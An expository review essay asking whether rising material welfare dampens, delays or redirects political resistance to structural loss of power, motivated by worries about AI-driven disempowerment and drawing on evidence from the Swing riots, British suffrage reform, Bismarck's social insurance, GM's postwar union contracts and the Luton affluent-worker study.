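# Do Material Gains Blunt Political Resistance to Structural Loss of Control?

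## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Social scientists have long asked whether people who grow richer resist less when they lose power. Social insurance in the nineteenth century, wage bargains after the Second World War and spending by oil states raised the question. Artificial intelligence (AI) has raised it again, because AI might make a country much richer while making most of its people less necessary to those who run it.

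A household can become better off while losing political influence. For example, the amount a two-earner household can afford to buy might rise by a third over fifteen years, partly because goods get cheaper and partly because the government pays every adult a yearly sum from taxes on highly automated companies. Over the same years, the couple's employers might acquire machines that could do both jobs, so a strike would cost them little. The government might also come to rely on taxes from a few dozen companies, so it would lose little revenue if households like this one stopped paying. Both adults would still vote, but ministers would no longer need a productive workforce to fund the state, so they would lose less by ignoring it.

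Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could erode human influence step by step, and that growth and apparent prosperity might mask the shift. Jedlička (2026) replies in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas the history of technology suggests there would be conflict. They disagree about how people behave when they gain in one way and lose in another, and history offers some evidence on this.

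### Gain, control, resistance and leverage

A material gain is a rise in what people can consume, whether it comes from wages, lower prices, public services or cash payments. A structural loss of control is a lasting fall in a group's ability to influence economic and political decisions, whatever its income. A class of workers whom no employer needs any more has probably lost control in this sense. A party's defeat in one election does not count, because the fall must be lasting.

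Resistance means action or voting intended to stop, slow or reverse a shift in power. Discontent alone does not count, because if it did, almost any unhappy population would qualify. This strict definition excludes a good deal of survey evidence.

Leverage is what a group can withhold or threaten, such as labour, taxes, votes or unrest, to make others take account of it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) treated power as a feature of a relation, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The household's employers once depended on it because they wanted work done and had few other ways to get it. When machines can do that work, employers depend less on the household and its power over them falls, even if nobody cuts its pay or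 breaks a strike.

The yearly payment has a similar effect. The household now wants something that only the government supplies, so the government has more power over it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution in general would give the state "economic leverage over humans". A material gain can therefore reduce its recipients' leverage, whatever its effect on their mood.

So a group can lose two separate things, the will to resist and the means to do it. Emerson made a similar distinction. The weaker party in a relation can change its values so that the other's demands hurt less. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it leaves the balance of power unchanged. The weaker party can also change the balance, for instance by finding another source for what it wants, or by joining with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do when they form a union. Emerson had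 changes of attitude in mind, not cash, but a payment that makes people mind less would also leave the balance of power unchanged.

Unionized workers may not strike because they are well paid and see no reason to, or because no employer needs them and a strike would have no force, however angry they are. Both cases look like industrial peace from outside, so the absence of strikes alone doesn't show whether workers have lost the will to resist or the means.

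Voter turnout can fall even when people have gained nothing materially, as happened in parts of the United States. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares counties hit hard by industrial robots with counties hit hard by Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. Both shocks reduced average household income by about the same amount, but turnout in presidential elections fell only where robots had spread. One standard deviation more exposure to robots reduced turnout by about one percentage point, and the paper estimates a total loss of roughly a million voters over an eight-year period. In a separate online experiment, respondents saw layoffs from automation as more inevitable than layoffs from imports, and saw the federal government as less able to deal with them. The people who stayed home could still vote, but they seem to have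 stopped believing that voting would achieve anything, which falls somewhere between losing the will to resist and losing the means.

### Less resistance, later resistance, or another target

A material gain dampens resistance if it permanently reduces how much people resist. It delays resistance if the same resistance comes later, and it redirects resistance if people resist a different target instead.

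Suppose two towns lose the same amount of control to the same distant company, and only one receives money. If the paid town holds fewer protests two years later, the money could have dampened, delayed or redirected resistance. If it still protests less after fifteen years, even though the loss of control has deepened, the money has probably dampened resistance. If it protests as much as the unpaid town by then, the money delayed resistance. If protests against the company are still rare but votes for a party that blames immigrants have risen, people have redirected their anger. A study therefore needs a long follow-up to distinguish dampening from delay, and it needs to count action against more than one target to detect redirection. It also needs some measure of leverage, because a town that had lost the means to resist would also protest little after fifteen years.

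*The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, by the economists Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), gives the classic account of delay. It describes a driver stuck in a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, the driver's spirits lift because the jam seems to have broken. If only the other lane keeps moving, the driver eventually suspects foul play and becomes ready to cross the line between the lanes. On this view, tolerance of other people's advances is "like a credit that falls due at a certain date". Time alone turns supporters into enemies, without a crash or other trigger, and rulers may get no warning. The theory differs from the "J-curve" of the sociologist James Davies, which traces revolutions to a sudden downturn after a long rise. A researcher who visited only during the hopeful years would wrongly conclude that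 gains had dampened resistance, when they had only delayed it.

Delaying resistance harms people more if they are losing leverage in the meantime. If a household loses patience in year fifteen, but its threat to strike stopped working in year ten, the outcome is much the same as if it had stayed content.

*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu, 2023) reports a survey experiment on redirection among Americans. After reading direct cues about machines displacing workers, Republicans became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to support higher tariffs. Respondents remained reluctant to support limits on the technology. The experiment shows that resistance can shift to a different target, but because Wu varied a threat rather than a material gain, it does not show that money causes the shift.

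### How a gain might work, and how it might fail

There are at least five ways in which a gain could lower resistance, and they do not predict the same things.

- Contentment: people who can buy more have less to complain about. If this is the main route, it should not matter who provides the gain or why.
- Gratitude to the giver. This needs a giver whom people can name, so a cheque from the president should do more than an equal fall in the price of food.
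- Fewer taxes to object to. A government that lives on oil money takes little from its residents, who then have less reason to demand a say in how it spends. The missing tax bill does the work here, and the size of any handout matters less.
- A split between winners and losers. A gain that reaches only some of a group can detach them from the rest, which hurts most when those who gain would have led the protest.
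- Hope of more to come, as in the tunnel. This can quiet even people who have received nothing.

Hirschman and Rothschild had evidence for the last route, although it sounds the least likely. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of respondents said their situation had worsened over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most of them agreed that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and pointed to jobs that friends and acquaintances had found. Such hope depends on people being able to imagine themselves in the place of those who are gaining. Hirschman and Rothschild expected almost none of it where the gains go to another ethnic or religious group, or to foreigners.

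A gain may also fail because it replaces the wrong thing. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey study of workers in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, starts from a puzzling finding in earlier research that income transfers and generous welfare did not appear to soften the political backlash to past waves of disruptive technology. One explanation in that literature is that workers had lost status, which a transfer may not restore. Similarly, Hirschman and Rothschild noticed that people who grow rich but still face barriers in other parts of life can stay disaffected for a long time, so the split between winners and losers may take years to appear.

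The money may also look like a bribe. Residents who might have accepted a factory as their fair share of a national burden may take an offer of cash as a sign that the factory is dangerous, or that the company thinks it can buy them. Economists call it crowding-out when an offer of money makes people less willing to accept something. If this happens, a bigger offer will not necessarily help.

Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1856 that development may also cause discontent that a stagnant economy would not, because people who see that life can improve may raise their hopes faster than their living standards rise. On this view, the growth that first gives people hope, as in the tunnel analogy, later makes them angry.

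### Why a rich, quiet country proves little

Prosperous countries with few strikes and little unrest are weak evidence that prosperity reduces resistance, because other explanations fit the same pattern. Peace may have made these countries rich, or some older feature, such as the way they were colonised or settled, may have produced both peace and wealth. Their people may also have lost the means to resist, or may be holding back because they still expect to gain later.

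There may also be resistance that nobody has counted. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, returned to the question of why people stayed quiet where one might expect upheaval. The question came from fieldwork almost fifty years earlier in a mining valley across parts of Kentucky and Tennessee, where outside companies owned the land. Gaventa's first answer was that power keeps some issues out of politics and, at the extreme, can lead people to accept and even defend an unjust order. The political scientist James Scott objected that there may have been resistance the researcher did not see. By 2018 Gaventa granted much of this. About 80 per cent of voters in the valley's four counties had backed Donald Trump in 2016, but over forty years the area had also produced two large community organisations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. The valley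 was poor throughout, so wealth does not explain whatever quiet there was.

Researchers have four main tools for doing better than a snapshot.

Comparing a country with itself over time tests whether its politics change as it grows richer. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to a related question, whether income causes democracy. The useful test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it grows richer, not whether the United States is both richer and more democratic than Colombia. Across 147 countries in the 1990s, those with twice the income scored about an eighth of the scale higher on democracy, a slope of 0.181. Comparing changes between 1970 and 1995 instead gave a slope of 0.032, with a standard error of 0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method removes the influence of whatever stays fixed in a country's history, but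 not of things that change at the same time as income. An average can also hide differences between countries. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) found significant effects of income that differed between former colonies and other countries.

An instrumental variable is an outside event that affects income and affects politics only through income. Rainfall is the textbook example, because dry years lower incomes in much of sub-Saharan Africa and no government controls the weather. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) used rainfall to estimate that democracy scores rose by 0.9 percentage points after a temporary 1 per cent fall in income. The estimate would be biased if drought also affected politics in another way, such as by driving farmers into the capital. And even if a brief loss of income makes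 democratic reform more likely, that does not imply that a lasting gain would make it less likely. Chugunova and colleagues used an instrument because the weakening of unions might have affected both robot purchases and voter turnout in American counties. They predicted the spread of robots in those counties from robot adoption by the same industries in five European countries.

A randomised trial assigns material gains by chance. If an agency can afford payments for 100 out of 200 villages and draws lots, the two groups should differ at the start only by luck, and a later gap in petitions or votes can be attributed to the money. Such trials provide the best available evidence on the effects of a payment. They are less informative about the loss of control, because no agency can draw lots to decide which half of an economy no longer requires workers, and a trial that ends after two years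 cannot detect a delay of ten years.

A survey experiment randomly assigns what people read or hear before they answer questions. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues varied what respondents in four English-speaking countries learned about the costs and benefits of automation, then asked whether a firm's decision to automate was fair and which policies they would support. In *Economic Development, Mobility, and Political Discontent*, Healy, Kosec and Mo (2017) tested Tocqueville's claim through face-to-face interviews in Pakistan. They subtly shifted how well off some respondents felt, how much social mobility others perceived, and both for a further group. Discontent with government rose when people felt they were losing ground in a mobile society. This supports the idea that expectations can rise faster than gains,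 but the study measured discontent minutes after a prompt, not whether people protested or voted.

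## Votes or social insurance in Europe, 1830 to 1914

Nineteenth-century Europe lets researchers study political unrest over decades, whereas a survey experiment records people's political views over a few minutes. European rulers tried to calm unrest both by extending the vote and by providing social insurance. British parliaments gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In the 1880s the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance for workers while his government banned their political organisations. Economists have studied why some rulers shared power and others provided benefits, and whether those benefits reduced unrest.

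### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

In the early nineteenth century English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. Then farmers began to buy threshing machines, which raised output per worker about fivefold if driven by horses and about tenfold if driven by water. In August 1830 labourers in Kent rioted, and over the following months the unrest spread along the roads, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other violence in 45 counties. These were the Swing riots, named after the mythical Captain Swing who signed threatening letters to farmers and parsons. Soldiers put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

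Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and old farming surveys to locate threshing machines, and compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent in those without. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain that was profitable to thresh by machine, and English farmers preferred to grow it on light soils. Parishes on heavy clay therefore had fewer machines, regardless of how discontented their labourers were. These parishes had been no calmer than others before the riots of 1830–32, but they had fewer riots in those years.

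That is fairly convincing evidence that the machines caused riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, and the soil method gives more than six. One reason for the gap is that most machines were never advertised in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

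Machines were less closely linked to riots where labourers had other work within reach. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes at the median distance, about 74 kilometres, from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link was only a third as strong in the nearer half. They reason that labourers who could leave for a factory town had less need to fight. They call this result suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample and parishes near the towns may have differed in other ways, such as wages. The evidence on enclosure points the same way. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep.

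A factory job or a cow gave labourers a living that did not depend on the farmer, so it brought them leverage as well as income. This made it different from the compensation that later governments would offer to some displaced workers. The quieter parishes therefore can't show whether money alone would have prevented unrest.

The rioters had no vote, but they may have slowed the spread of machines. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting rates fell for decades in areas where there had been riots. The 2020 article does not repeat this claim.

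### Why rulers might share power when they could pay

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why a rich minority may not be able to quell unrest with temporary handouts. Handouts look cheaper than giving the poor majority the vote, which the rich can expect to raise taxes permanently.

Their model has a rich elite, which starts out in power, and a poor majority. In some years the poor are able to revolt, and in others they are not. Call the chance of a threat in any given year q. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth before the poor can share out the rest. Each year runs in the same order:

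1. Everyone learns whether there is a threat.
2. The elite either extends the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes for good, or keeps power and decides how much to tax and hand out.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt.

The elite pays the poor only when it feels threatened. When it offers them money in a year of threat, the poor therefore count on payments only in that year and in any later years of threat. The elite would promise more, but nobody could hold it to the promise once the threat had passed. Economists call this a commitment problem. The vote gets around it by letting the poor set taxes even in years without a threat.

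The algebra is short. Let T be the most that a poor person can gain from redistribution in one year, and let β be the weight people put on next year compared with this one. Then, at best:

value of payments = value of the vote − β(1 − q)T / (1 − β)

The last term is the money the poor will not receive in years when there is no threat of revolt. If the threat is permanent (q = 1), the term is zero and payments are worth as much to the poor as votes. As threats become rarer, payments are worth less and less compared with votes, and below some critical value of q the poor would rather revolt than take the money.

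Suppose, using invented numbers, that people discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year. A sum received every year, starting now, is then worth ten times its yearly amount, and nine-tenths of that value comes from future years. Revolt would bring the poor 8 a year, worth 80 in all. The rulers can pay 20 a year, but do so only in years of threat.

| What the rulers offer | What it is worth to the poor | Does it beat revolt (80)? |
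|---|---|---|
| Payments, with a threat one year in four | 20 + 9 × 5 = 65 | No |
| Payments, with a threat three years in four | 20 + 9 × 15 = 155 | Yes |
| A vote that secures 9 a year | 90 | Yes |

With these numbers the payments start to work when threats come at least one year in three. The vote works however rare the threats are, even though 9 is less than half of 20, because it pays out in quiet years as well. (In the model itself voters would take the full amount every year. The lower figure shows that a modest secure sum can beat a large insecure one.)

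In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers keep paying the poor only while the poor can threaten revolt. They conclude, while admitting it looks paradoxical, that a well-organised working class gets money instead of the vote. Because it can threaten revolt in most years, its rulers' promises to keep paying are believable. Such promises are not believable to a disorganised working class that can rarely threaten revolt, so rulers have to give it the vote when it does. If the poor permanently lost the power to threaten revolt, as some writers fear could happen under AI, rulers in this model would offer them neither money nor the vote.

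The kind of payment matters too. In a second version of the model, people can invest once they have enough money to do so. A single transfer may then start a sustained rise in the incomes of the poor and delay democracy for a very long time. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Both redistributed farmland around 1950 under threat from communist China, with South Korea redistributing half of its farmland. Both stayed relatively equal and democratised much later.

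The weakest assumption is that nobody can take the vote away. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen but argue that excluding people becomes harder once they have voted and formed parties. If so, the vote is a safer promise than a payment partly because it helps people organise, and it would be worth less to people who could not defend it.

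The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) listed the paper among the work behind that year's economics prize. In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction under the same title, which anyone building on the paper's algebra should also read.

### Fear of revolution and the British vote

Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, gave a motive that fits the model well: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But politicians have reasons to exaggerate a danger, so researchers have looked for evidence that fear changed votes.

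In March 1831 the House of Commons passed the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey needed a bigger majority and called an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The Swing riots had peaked since the previous election, and some constituencies had seen far more of them than others. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and tested whether the parties that favoured reform, the Whigs and the Radicals, did better where there had been more riots.

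Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share of a constituency's seats, after controlling for their share in 1826. The same riots were unrelated to the 1830 result, which is reassuring because most of them happened after that election. Across England, the reformers' average share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent, nearly two-fifths of the rise (Aidt and Franck call it about half). Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole rise. One of these methods used travel time from the Kent village where the riots began to predict the number of riots in each place.

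Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reexamines the study and rejects the larger estimates, which he attributes to treating the effect of a riot as uniform when it varied from place to place. He concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots carried the bill nor the claim that voters acted out of fear of revolution. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck's own work on the one-vote majority of March 1831, gives an important role to peaceful agitation and mass support for reform, and some to political expedience. The riots probably helped the reformers a little, but it is much more doubtful that they decided the outcome.

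A further difficulty for the model is that the labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The 1832 Act enfranchised householders and tenants with property above a certain value, and raised the electorate from about 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a partial extension like this is useless because the poor still cannot set taxes. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would cut the ties between radical leaders and the poor. If so, the reform was meant to split the opposition by giving power to the people who might have led it, while the government used soldiers against the rest.

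Evidence from the rest of Europe covers more countries but is less conclusive. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarise a study of European countries between 1820 and 1938. A revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 per cent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries, and the link was stronger between countries close in distance or language. Within days of the bloodshed in Vienna and Berlin in March 1848, for instance, the Danish king offered a liberal constitution to the crowd outside his palace. However, revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, and a shared language would help with both. Roger Congleton has also objected that European governments usually reformed through their existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect.

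Party rivalry may also explain why governments extended the vote, especially in 1867, when the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli passed a more radical reform than the Liberal bill he had helped to defeat. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli was chasing votes. The reform enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the Conservative countryside, and the party lost the next election.

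Whatever caused the British reforms, redistribution slowly followed. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds enrolled in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent by 1900. Gaining a share of power did not make people passive. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that areas which gained representation in 1832 went on to petition more, partly because civil society there had become better organised.

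### Bismarck's insurance and the socialist vote

Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's account this is why its rulers could offer workers social insurance instead of sharing power. Men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, but it could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote. Workers therefore lacked the control over government that the model assumes comes with the vote.

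Bismarck tried repression before social insurance. After two attempts on the emperor's life, which the government blamed on the socialists without clear evidence, a law of 1878 prohibited most activities of the socialist party and the trade unions. Within a year the authorities had banned more than 200 associations and 400 publications, although socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as private individuals. Germany then introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884, and old-age and disability insurance in 1889. Bismarck wanted to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed".

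Sickness insurance accounted for 89 per cent of the spending before 1890. It gave industrial workers a doctor, medicine, and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks of illness. This was a real gain, and according to later research it lengthened lives, but workers paid two-thirds of the contributions themselves and their employers paid the other third.

The socialists had won 9.1 per cent of the vote in 1877. Their share fell after the ban, recovered in 1884 and 1887, and in 1890 they won more votes than any other party. Bismarck left office that year. The socialists might still have won more votes without the insurance. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting 2025) is the first quantitative attempt to test this.

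About 35 per cent of industrial workers already had sickness cover from factory funds, craft funds or miners' guilds, and the new law changed little for them. Kersting therefore compared constituencies where the law newly insured many people with those where it newly insured few. The comparison covered 229 Prussian constituencies and seven elections from 1874 to 1890, and allowed for how many industrial workers lived in each constituency. Before the law, the socialist vote followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards it grew faster where more people were newly insured. Each additional percentage point of the population that the law covered was associated with a socialist vote share about 0.8 points higher, when the average share over the whole period was only 5.6 per cent. The parties in Bismarck's coalition seem to have lost ground, though that estimate is less precise.

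The reform therefore appears to have increased the socialist vote, which it was meant to reduce. Two features of the study limit this conclusion. The socialist advantage had already appeared in the 1884 election, before the insurance started that December, so the first voters to respond were reacting to the law before they had received any sick pay. Kersting's comparison also can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere, so it would miss the change if the insurance made all German workers slightly less inclined to vote socialist.

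Kersting's explanation is that the socialists got the credit. Bismarck told the Reichstag that even the modest progress made so far would not exist without social democracy and the fear of it, and the socialists used the remark in their campaigns. A worker who believed Bismarck also had a practical reason to vote socialist, to keep the government afraid and the benefits coming. Kersting does not go this far, but a sensible person in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would behave this way.

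The insurance also gave the socialists something to organise while the ban was closing their clubs. Workers could choose a mutual fund run by their own side over the other schemes. These funds cost workers more because employers did not contribute, yet about 800,000 joined one in 1885 alone, almost a fifth of all insured workers. The party held more than 1,000 events to recruit them. A cash handout would probably not have helped the socialists organise in this way.

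Employers still needed these workers. Between 1882 and 1895 employment grew by 57 per cent in metals and machinery and by 32 per cent in mining. The workers had lost the legal right to organise, but their economic leverage was probably growing while the government tried to win them over. Bismarck's experience is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a payment when nobody needs their labour.

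The insurance may have changed what socialists wanted, even if it did not reduce their vote. Their deputies became more willing to bargain, and in the mid-1880s 19 of the 24 were ready to support a government subsidy for steamship lines because it would create work in the shipyards. Kersting also found no evidence that the party gained more from the insurance where its illegal radical newspaper had readers. By 1912 the Social Democrats were the largest party in the Reichstag and, according to Macmillan's *The German Empire*, had largely given up revolution for gradual reform. The party had voted against all three insurance laws, but *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) records that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and Social Democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labour courts and other welfare institutions.

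Parliamentary democracy came to Germany in 1918–19, when the army had collapsed and the old elite feared revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as a case in which payments delayed a transfer of power until a bigger shock arrived. Many socialists had stopped calling for revolution by then, and without the war the delay might have lasted much longer.

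## Higher wages in place of control in the postwar decades

Bismarck's government offered workers insurance while banning their organisations. After the Second World War, workers in the rich democracies had the vote and legal unions, and employers badly needed their labour. Some unions used this leverage to ask for a say in running companies. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main union in the American car industry, did so in 1945 and a few years later settled for higher pay and benefits instead.

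### The General Motors contracts

Four days after the victory over Japan, the UAW asked for a 30 per cent pay rise, to keep weekly earnings at their wartime level. It wanted General Motors (GM) to pay for the rise without charging more for its cars. Walter Reuther, who ran the union's GM department, argued that higher wages at steady prices would let everyone in the country buy more. According to Time's *Finish Fight?*, the union admitted that GM might be unable to afford this but wanted the company to prove it by opening its books. Harvey (1945) reported that the union offered to let three arbitrators settle the dispute, provided they could see the accounts and any pay rise came without a price rise.

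GM refused to open its books. History Matters' *GM Rejects Reuther's Call to "Open the Books"* reproduces part of a bargaining session in which Harry Coen, a personnel manager, told the union that prices were "none of your damned business". Coen also doubted that the picketers cared about GM's accounts. Reuther agreed that they wouldn't care if GM paid a satisfactory wage, and said they would ask to see the accounts only if GM said it couldn't pay one.

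About 320,000 GM workers struck for 113 days. In March 1946 they won a raise of 18.5 cents an hour, close to what Ford and Chrysler had already conceded, but Minchin notes in *A Broad Battle* that GM did not open its books. The following year Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which limited the right to strike.

GM was spending $3.5 billion on expansion and wanted no more long stoppages. In 1948 it offered to raise wages automatically with consumer prices, and to add 2 per cent a year so that workers would share in rising productivity. In exchange, the union would leave production and investment decisions to management. Reuther disliked the offer but accepted it, because prices were rising fast and members needed the money. In May 1950 the two sides signed a five-year contract that made both formulas more generous, added a pension, and committed GM to paying half the cost of a new health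 insurance plan. It covered 275,000 workers, and MotorCities puts the cost to GM at $1 billion. Fortune named it the Treaty of Detroit and thought GM had got a good deal, because managers could plan models, production and factories years ahead.

Union members disagreed about the contract they had signed. The union's newspaper, United Automobile Worker (1951), welcomed the wage formulas as a step towards "greater security and dignity" and expected further victories. Jason (1950), in *UAW's Contract Victory at GM Marks a Turning Point*, also called the contract a victory, but thought it dangerous to sign for five years.

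The union had never set car prices or chosen where GM built its factories, so it mostly gave up a claim to control rather than control it already had. From then on, as *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts* describes, it confined its national demands to wages and benefits. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2018) adds that the union stopped challenging the basic principles of American capitalism. It made more specific concessions inside the factories in 1948, including giving up the right to protest when managers moved people between jobs. But its members could still strike during a contract over safety, line speeds and production standards.

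The decisions left to management mattered a great deal. From the 1950s the union urged the companies to build small cars, and the companies told it to stay out of managerial decisions. Minchin argues that this left the companies badly placed when imports arrived. Employment at GM fell from over 400,000 in 1970 to around 200,000 in 1998. Because the union had no say over models, it is impossible to know whether giving it one would have led to a better result.

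After adjusting for inflation, median pay and benefits for American men aged 35 to 44 with only a high school education nearly doubled between 1950 and 1973. But not all car workers shared steadily in this gain. Bunk's *Detroit Autoworkers' Elusive Postwar Boom* disputes the usual account that a boom began with the 1950 contracts, and notes that Chrysler's contract followed a 104-day strike that left nearly 100,000 workers in despair.

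### Local strikes and the walkout of 1970

Higher wages limited national strikes at GM for two decades, but workers continued to strike locally. Between 1955 and 1970, the company lost 14.9 million working hours to a short national strike in 1964 and 101.4 million to local strikes. Workers brought 11,600 local demands to contract talks in 1958, 31,000 in 1967 and about 38,000 in 1970. The largest group in 1970, nearly 15,000, concerned working conditions.

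In September 1970 more than 400,000 workers began a 67-day strike against GM. Nationally, they demanded higher wages, retirement after thirty years, and an end to a cap on cost-of-living raises that the union had accepted in 1967. America (1970) called the settlement "a glorious victory". It raised the average worker's pay of $4 an hour by 51 cents in the first year. Workers at some factories stayed out for months longer over local grievances.

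The union did not renew its demand for a say over prices and accounts, while resistance to the way managers ran the assembly line grew. The union may have dropped its demand because it had lost a 113-day strike over prices and then faced a hostile law. If so, it accepted the wage formulas because it lacked the means to win control, and we can't conclude from this contrast that money weakened the first kind of resistance and only delayed the second.

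The timing of the later unrest is also hard to attribute to the contract. American unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent by 1969, which made strikers hard to replace, and inflation was reducing what wages could buy. Strikes were also increasing in other countries. Britain, which had no equivalent of the Treaty of Detroit, lost fewer than 5 million working days to strikes in 1968 and 23.9 million in 1972.

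Generational change probably played some part. By 1970, 42 per cent of the union's members at Chrysler were under thirty. They were children when Reuther signed the 1950 contract, and union leaders thought them much less willing to put up with compulsory overtime and dangerous work. A wage bargain may satisfy workers who remember what came before it but mean less to those who start work once it is normal. A factory's record would then show resistance returning after a delay, even if no individual worker had changed their mind.

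### Well-paid workers in Luton

Strikes do not show what well-paid workers thought or how they voted. Writers had long disagreed about how high wages affect workers' politics. Around 1790 the Scottish scholar John Millar observed that high wages made labourers bolder in claiming political rights, but in the 1870s and 1880s Friedrich Engels argued that prosperity had given British workers a craving for respectability and a taste for middle-class ideas.

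By the late 1950s most commentators in Britain sided with Engels. The Conservatives had won three elections in a row with rising majorities, and manual workers were buying houses, cars and washing machines. Politicians on the left and right concluded, with very little direct evidence, that affluence was turning the working class into a middle class, a process sociologists called embourgeoisement.

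In *The Affluent Worker and the Thesis of Embourgeoisement*, Goldthorpe, Lockwood and colleagues (1967) tested the theory that well-paid workers were becoming middle-class. They chose Luton, where the theory should be easiest to confirm. It was a booming town north of London, full of newcomers who had moved there for wages and housing, away from the older industrial regions and their traditions. If well-paid workers had not become middle-class in Luton, they were unlikely to have done so in the rest of Britain.

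Their sample was 229 manual workers from a car maker, a ball-bearing manufacturer and a chemical company. All were married men aged 21 to 46 who regularly earned at least £17 a week in October 1962. The researchers interviewed each man at work and again at home with his wife. They also interviewed 54 white-collar workers for comparison. The two groups had similar incomes and possessions.

The manual workers had not moved to the right. Of the 212 who had been old enough to vote in 1959, 71 per cent reported voting Labour and 15 per cent Conservative. Labour's share was at least as high as among manual workers nationally, in an election the Conservatives were supposed to have won because of affluence. Better-paid men were slightly more likely to vote Conservative, but this link disappeared when the researchers looked at union members and non-members separately. Family and workplace ties mattered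 more than income. Among men with the most white-collar connections, such as a wife in an office job, 21 per cent planned to vote Conservative, compared with 7 per cent of those with the fewest.

Many of these men had individually made a bargain like the one at GM. Among machinists and assemblers, 60 per cent found the job monotonous and 62 per cent had liked an earlier job better. When the researchers asked why they stayed, about two-thirds of the manual workers mentioned pay, compared with 30 per cent of the white-collar workers. Three-quarters of the manual workers were on permanent shift work, and most relied on overtime. They had knowingly given up variety and independence for a higher income.

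This did not make them leave their unions. More than a third had joined one only after starting their current job. But most saw the union as a practical service that protected their pay and conditions, and few saw it as part of a movement to change society. They felt more attached to Labour. Of the regular Labour voters, 70 per cent gave class-related reasons, such as that the party stood for working people, and 24 per cent named material benefits they expected from it. Goldthorpe and colleagues thought that voters who named material benefits might defect if the Conservatives offered a better deal.

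The Luton study is good evidence against the idea that rising income automatically changes political loyalties, but weaker evidence about resistance. A Labour vote in 1959 was not necessarily an attempt to stop or reverse a shift in power, and the men had little reason to feel they were losing power, since only 13 per cent had ever been out of work for more than a month. The study also has no record of what the same men thought when they were poorer, and men who had moved to Luton for the money may have cared less about control from the start.

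Goldthorpe and colleagues concluded that the workers thought of class mainly in terms of money, and seldom in terms of power. Savage (2005), in *Working-Class Identities in the 1960s*, reread 227 of the original questionnaires and found that the two were hard to separate. When these men talked about money, they often meant inherited wealth, private education and the ability to do as one liked. Only 5 per cent failed to mention an upper class, and 55 per cent named it first. One described tycoons who would "hang on for grim death" to what they had inherited. If Savage is right, comfortable workers knew who held power, but they insisted above all that they themselves were ordinary people, which did not amount to organising against the rich.

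The historian Jon Lawrence, in an article from the University of Cambridge, objects that the researchers used their own ideas of class taste to classify people in Luton. This criticism mostly concerns how middle-class the workers' habits were and does not undermine the voting figures.

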